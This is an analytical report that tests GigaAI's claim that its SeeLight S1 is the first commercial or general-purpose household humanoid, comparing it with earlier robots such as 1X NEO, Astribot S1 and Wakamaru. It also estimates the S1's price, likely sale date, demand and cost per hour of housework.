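Very large forecasts for humanoids are a poor guide to the household market. China Daily cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that China will have 302.3 million humanoids by 2050. The bank expected about nine in ten humanoids worldwide to do industrial and commercial work. If the same split applied in China, about 30 million would be in homes, about one for every 16 households counted in 2020.

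## Was it the first commercial household humanoid?

The S1 was not the first commercial household humanoid. By early December 2026 GigaAI doesn't appear to have sold any S1s or published a retail price, so the robot was not yet a commercial product. GigaAI's main claim is more modest: that the S1 is China's first general-purpose household humanoid. That is arguable but doubtful, because other Chinese companies had already shown robots that fit most of that description.

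### Who claimed what

In May, eWeek wrote that GigaAI describes the S1 as China's first general-purpose household humanoid robot, while tech360.tv states this as fact.

The Chinese wording is slightly different. 武 calls the S1 中国首个面向家庭场景的通用机器人 ("China's first general-purpose robot for home settings"). The article calls the S1 a humanoid elsewhere, but not in this phrase or the headline. Without that word, the claim is harder to defend because it covers general-purpose home robots of every shape.

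Shen and Du write that the S1 is the first such humanoid to enter real households on a trial basis, but the source they cite, 武's China News Service article, doesn't quite support this. 武 wrote that the S1 was the first of its kind and, separately, that 100 of them had been placed in a residential community. Shen and Du seem to have merged the two statements. Their headline also leaves out the household part and calls the S1 "China's first general-purpose humanoid robot", which is far from true.

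According to humanoid.guide's summary of a Fast Company article, GigaAI describes the S1 as a "commercial robotic butler", but the summary doesn't call it the first. GigaAI doesn't appear to have used the full phrase "first commercial household humanoid", which probably combines "first" from the Chinese reports with "commercial" from Fast Company.

| Version of the claim | Where it appears | Whose claim it is |
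|---|---|---|
| China's first general-purpose household humanoid | eWeek, tech360.tv | GigaAI's |
| China's first general-purpose robot for home settings | 武 | The reporter's wording, probably based on GigaAI's |
| First general-purpose humanoid to enter real homes on trial | Shen and Du | The press's |
| First large-scale trial of such a robot in real homes | eWeek, in June | The press's, credited to Chinese media |
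| First consumer robot brand to operate at scale in homes | 中华网 | GigaAI's |
| A commercial household humanoid | humanoid.guide, from Fast Company | Credited to GigaAI, second-hand |

The claim about operating at scale comes from 中华网's promotional article, which refers to SeeLight as "we". The original wording is 首个在家庭场景中规模化运营的C端机器人品牌 ("the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in homes"). This is literally false, because robot vacuum brands have operated in millions of homes for years, but GigaAI presumably meant general-purpose robots.

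### Six tests

A robot can meet some of the criteria for "first commercial household humanoid" without meeting the others. It should have a humanoid form, which needs only a head, torso and two arms. It should be built for homes and be general-purpose, able to do several unrelated chores. To count as commercial, it should be available to order at a set price, and paying households should have received it. It should also work without teleoperation, because otherwise the customer is partly paying for a remote human worker.

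| | SeeLight S1 | 1X NEO | Astribot S1 | X Square's Quanta X1 Pro | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2026 | October 2025 | April 2024 | Home service began March 2026 | May 2024 |
| Humanoid form | Yes, on wheels | Yes, on legs | Yes, on wheels | Yes, on wheels | Yes, on legs |
| General-purpose | Several chores shown | Several chores, most with an operator | Several chores in a video | A few living-room chores | Buyers have to add household skills |
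| Built for homes | Yes | Yes | Homes and workplaces | Used in homes | Homes and small businesses |
| Orderable at a price | No | Yes, October 2025 | No published household price | As a service, March 2026 | Yes, 2024 |
| Delivered to paying households | No | Due by the end of 2026, unconfirmed | No known case | Visits since March 2026 | On sale, but not as a housekeeper |
| Works without teleoperation | Claimed | Not for most tasks | Claimed for its launch video | Mostly, with an engineer present | Not shown for housework |

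None of the five clearly passes every test. The SeeLight S1 does well on the first three but fails both tests that involve money.

### 1X NEO

NEO has the best claim to be the first general-purpose household humanoid that people could order. 1X opened preorders in October 2025, nearly seven months before GigaAI unveiled the S1. The price was $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X called NEO the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot", and in December 2025 Touretzky noted that it was being billed as the first humanoid home robot.

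A preorder is a weaker commitment than a sale. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that customers had to pay only a $200 deposit, or 1% of the price, and that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year. In September, China Daily still described NEO as open for reservations.

NEO was on sale by late October, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026). The headline, that humanoids have finally arrived in people's flats, may mean that deliveries had begun, but there is no clear confirmation that ordinary customers had received their robots. If they had, NEO would pass every test except autonomy.

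### Astribot S1

The Astribot S1 has almost the same name as GigaAI's robot and a similar design, with a wheeled base and two-fingered grippers. Astribot, a Shenzhen start-up, released footage of a prototype in April 2024 and launched the robot that August. New Atlas' *Humanoid homebot tackles impressive array of household chores* describes a launch video in which the robot makes waffles, serves tea, vacuums a room and feeds a cat.

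Astribot said that the footage ran at normal speed and that nobody controlled the robot remotely, except to play with the cat. Similar assurances would make GigaAI's video more convincing. New Atlas also noticed a cable attached to the base at one point, so the robot may not have run on its battery alone.

The Astribot S1 casts serious doubt on GigaAI's claim to have made China's first general-purpose household humanoid. GigaAI could reply that its robot is meant only for homes, whereas humanoid.guide's *Welcome, Astribot S1!* describes Astribot's as suited to both service and industrial work. That difference is real but narrow, because GigaAI's similar-looking Maker H01 was also meant for both, and the company doesn't say what it changed to make the SeeLight S1 a household robot.

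### X Square's cleaning service

Customers have been booking X Square Robot's robot to work in their homes since March 2026, two months before GigaAI's launch, though the company doesn't sell it to families. *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* calls the robot the nation's first home cleaning robot in the consumer service market. That claim also seems too broad, given how long robot vacuums have been on sale, but it is better supported than GigaAI's because customers have used the service.

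It is less clear that anyone pays for the robot itself, since a booking costs the same without it. Lim reports that bookings with the robot previously sold for half price. The customer is paying for the human cleaner who comes with it. X Square seems to value the visits mainly as training, and a company representative told Lim that working in real homes was much more effective for this than the alternatives.

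X Square's chief operating officer, Yang Qian, told Shenzhen Daily that the robot plans and carries out tasks without relying on scripts or remote control. Lim was told that it works mostly autonomously but needs help when it gets stuck. It does a limited range of chores and often needs help, which weakens the case for calling it a general-purpose housekeeper.

### Unitree G1

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, began selling its G1 humanoid in 2024, though the robot isn't much use around the house. *Humanoid Robot Price Break*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the G1's starting price as $16,000 in January 2025 and says the robot is designed for household and small-business uses. It also lists a rival, EngineAI's PM01, at $13,700. Both robots were therefore on sale at close to GigaAI's 2027 target price more than a year before the SeeLight S1 appeared.

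The G1 can climb stairs and avoid obstacles, and in a demonstration video it cracks eggs. But it is only 1.3 metres tall, carries about 2.3 kilograms and runs for two hours on a battery. The basic model walks well and comes with a radio controller, but it does not put laundry away. Versions that buyers can program cost $40,000 to $68,000. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has said that home use remains challenging, tech360.tv reports.

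### Other earlier household robots

Chinese companies were showing humanoids for the home long before 2026. At the CES electronics show in January 2019, the Shenzhen company UBTECH demonstrated its two-legged Walker in a mock home, where it fetched a drink and hung up a bag. Walker didn't become a household product, but it still weighs against GigaAI's claim, which is about the first model rather than the first sale.

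tech360.tv's report on the S1 mentions another rival. OneRobotics, also in Shenzhen, announced a 45 million yuan deal in the week of GigaAI's launch to collect data with its OneRo H1 robots, including data on tidying and fetching things in kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms. The company had shown the OneRo H1, a wheeled robot with two arms, as a household helper at CES that January. It is hard to see a definition of "general-purpose household humanoid" that includes the SeeLight S1 and excludes this robot.

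The M1, a small home humanoid that Zeroth Robotics (2026) announced on 4 January, is a weaker rival for the title of first commercial household humanoid. The company advertises it for everyday care, learning and household assistance. A robot that small may be good company and useful for reminders, but it couldn't do most of the chores in GigaAI's video.

Companies outside China sold household humanoids much earlier, although those robots couldn't do housework. In September 2005 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries put 100 units of Wakamaru on sale in Japan for about $14,000 each. Wakamaru was a metre tall, with two arms and a wheeled base, and could talk to elderly people and remind them to take their medicine. SoftBank began selling its wheeled humanoid Pepper to Japanese households in June 2015, and the first 1,000 sold out in about a minute.

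### Which version survives

The S1 was not the first commercial household humanoid. NEO was on sale earlier if the robot must be able to do chores, and Wakamaru came about two decades earlier if it need only look roughly human and live with a family. Even tech360.tv's launch report said that no humanoid for household errands was commercially available, which would include the S1.

GigaAI's claim to China's first general-purpose household humanoid probably fails too, because the Astribot S1 and the OneRo H1 came earlier. GigaAI might argue that neither rival had shown such a long and varied day of housework. But most of the evidence for that day comes from the company's own video, and being the first to film 14 chores would be a much smaller achievement than making the first such robot.

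The claim to be first into real homes is also doubtful, because X Square's robots had been working in customers' homes since March. Those robots left after three-hour visits, though, while GigaAI planned for its robots to stay.

The best-supported claim is therefore the one in eWeek's June article, that this was China's first large-scale trial in real homes. Putting a hundred general-purpose humanoids in occupied flats at the same time may well have been new in China. But it is unclear how many S1s were ever in occupied flats, and the Shanghai company 未来不远 said in July that more than 500 households were paying for its robots, without making clear when they had started. For now, it is safer to call the S1 one of the first Chinese humanoids designed for general housework.

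Companies can easily create a "first" by adding adjectives. UBTECH (2026), for example, calls its U1 the world's first full-size, mass-produced, "ultra-bionic" (very lifelike) humanoid. In the body of the announcement, UBTECH claims only that the U1 is the first such robot designed for mass production.

### The price target and the sale date

Zhu Zheng aims to halve the S1's hardware price to below 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) by June 2027, which implies that each robot now costs around 200,000 yuan. Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, said his team was trying to lower costs by producing more robots and using Chinese-made core components.

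It is unclear whether 100,000 yuan is what a family would pay or what GigaAI would spend on the hardware. Companies usually charge more than the hardware costs because they also pay for software, delivery, repairs and staff. If the hardware cost 100,000 yuan and accounted for 70% of the retail price, a family would pay about 143,000 yuan.

The sale date is also uncertain. humanoid.guide, citing Fast Company, says GigaAI expects the S1 to reach stores in June 2027 at about $15,000 if the trials go to plan. tech360.tv gives June 2027 only as the deadline for reducing the hardware price. Both reports may come from the same remark by Zhu. If so, Fast Company may have reported a cost target as a launch date.

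A launch in June 2027 would be ambitious. GigaAI announced in May that the free family trial would take place in the first half of 2027, which would leave almost no time to fix any problems the families found. Zhu himself expects significant breakthroughs in commercializing household robots by 2028.

Sales of the S1 don't appear to have begun anywhere. GigaAI plans to test robots as greeters and guides in Red Star Macalline's furniture malls and may open showrooms there, but 中华网 mentions no plan to sell the S1 in them. A lack of shops isn't the reason, since Wuhan already had one for humanoid robots in February, modelled on a car dealership and offering sales, parts and servicing (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *China's First Humanoid Robot 7S Store in Hubei Province Generating Buzz*, 2026).

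### Would families pay that much?

GigaAI's survey, in which respondents found 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable, is hard to interpret. China Daily doesn't give the number of respondents, how GigaAI chose them or what it told them the robot could do. People who answer a robot company's survey may be unusually interested in robots, and they can call a price acceptable without committing to pay it. Many respondents probably imagined a robot that does the chores reliably.

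Even if the survey is accurate, GigaAI would have to meet its target just to reach the top of the acceptable range. 武 also interviewed people on the street, who mostly wanted to know whether a household robot would be useful and worth the money. One said it should improve people's quality of life and not be a passing novelty.

Evidence of demand from other companies is mixed. UBTECH's U1 starts at 119,800 yuan, above the range in GigaAI's survey, yet its founder told TechNode (2026) that it had received more than 11,000 orders since 2 June. KrASIA reports 13,361 orders by the launch on 30 June. These are company figures for orders placed before the first deliveries, and the buyers may include businesses. The U1 is also a companion designed for long-term interaction, so its orders are weak evidence of demand for robots that do housework.

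China Daily reported in September that the consumer robot business of Swancor, the parent company of the T1's maker, had received 210 million yuan in advance payments in the first half of 2026. However, Chan (2026) reports in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* that Chinese makers were finding it difficult to attract buyers.

Very few humanoids had reached private homes before then. KrASIA cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that less than 0.8% of the humanoids shipped in 2025 went to private households. Worldwide shipments that year were below 20,000 by most estimates, so fewer than 160 would have gone to homes. If a company did put 100 into homes in 2026, it would have noticeably increased the number there.

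### What an hour of housework would cost

A robot's price is easier to judge as a cost per hour. Suppose a family pays 100,000 yuan for an S1 and gets one useful hour of housework from it every day for five years:

100,000 ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ 55 yuan an hour

This doesn't include repairs or electricity. By comparison, X Square's three-hour booking for 149 yuan works out at about 50 yuan an hour for a human cleaner in Shenzhen or Beijing. Wuhan is cheaper, so around 40 yuan an hour is plausible there. To match that, the S1 would have to cost 73,000 yuan or do about an hour and 20 minutes of useful work a day.

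The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Yuan per useful hour |
|---|---|
| 100,000 yuan, five years, one hour a day | 55 |
| Price of 50,000 yuan | 27 |
| Price of 200,000 yuan, about the current cost | 110 |
| Two useful hours a day | 27 |
| Robot lasts three years | 91 |
| Repairs cost 5% of the price each year | 68 |
| A quarter of the work fails | 73 |

Electricity adds little to the cost. If the robot used 300 watts for five hours a day, the power would cost less than one yuan a day at ordinary Chinese household rates. The last row is roughly in line with the Maker H01's average success rate of 74.1% on tasks GigaAI had specifically trained it for. That row excludes the time a family member would spend finishing the job or cleaning up after the robot.

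A "useful hour" should mean the work a person would do in an hour. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots take two to ten times as long. If the S1 took five times as long, it would have to run for five hours a day to do one useful hour of work, which its eight-hour battery allows. If it took ten times as long, it would need to recharge partway through. If it took five times as long but ran for only one hour a day, each useful hour would cost 274 yuan.

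A family can also hire a cleaner only for the hours it needs. A three-hour booking every week at X Square's price would cost about 39,000 yuan over five years, well under half the target price of an S1, and the cleaner could scrub the shower and mop the floor. The robot would save money only for a family that wanted much more help than that.

The best argument for the robot is that it is there all day. Nobody can book a cleaner for ten minutes after breakfast, ten after dinner and ten when the dryer finishes. Families might pay more per hour for this, just as they pay for a dishwasher that runs for only an hour or two a day. But the S1 would have to be reliable enough to do these jobs unsupervised, or the family would save little time.

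### How the target compares with rival prices

| Robot | Purchase price | Yuan per hour, at one hour a day for five years |
|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1 | 100,000 yuan (target for June 2027) | 55 |
| Unitree G1 | $16,000, about 108,000 yuan | 59 |
| UBTECH U1 Lite | 119,800 yuan | 66 |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, about 135,000 yuan | 74 |

The S1 would be the cheapest of the four, but it is the only one without a published price, and its rivals could become cheaper by mid-2027. The G1 and the U1 aren't close substitutes for the S1, because the G1 doesn't come with household skills and the U1 Lite is a half-body version of a robot designed mainly for companionship.

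Renting NEO, the closest competitor, for $499 a month would cost about 111 yuan per useful hour, and a customer who kept it for more than 40 months would pay more than the purchase price. Renting still makes sense for a new kind of product, because a family that finds the robot useless can return it after six months, having paid about $3,000. GigaAI could reduce its customers' risk in the same way, but it hasn't announced a rental plan.

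NEO may still be easier to justify in the United States than the S1 is in Wuhan. Used for the same one hour a day over five years, NEO costs about $11 an hour, while American house cleaners commonly charge $25 or more. In Wuhan, cleaners probably charge less per hour than the S1 would cost.
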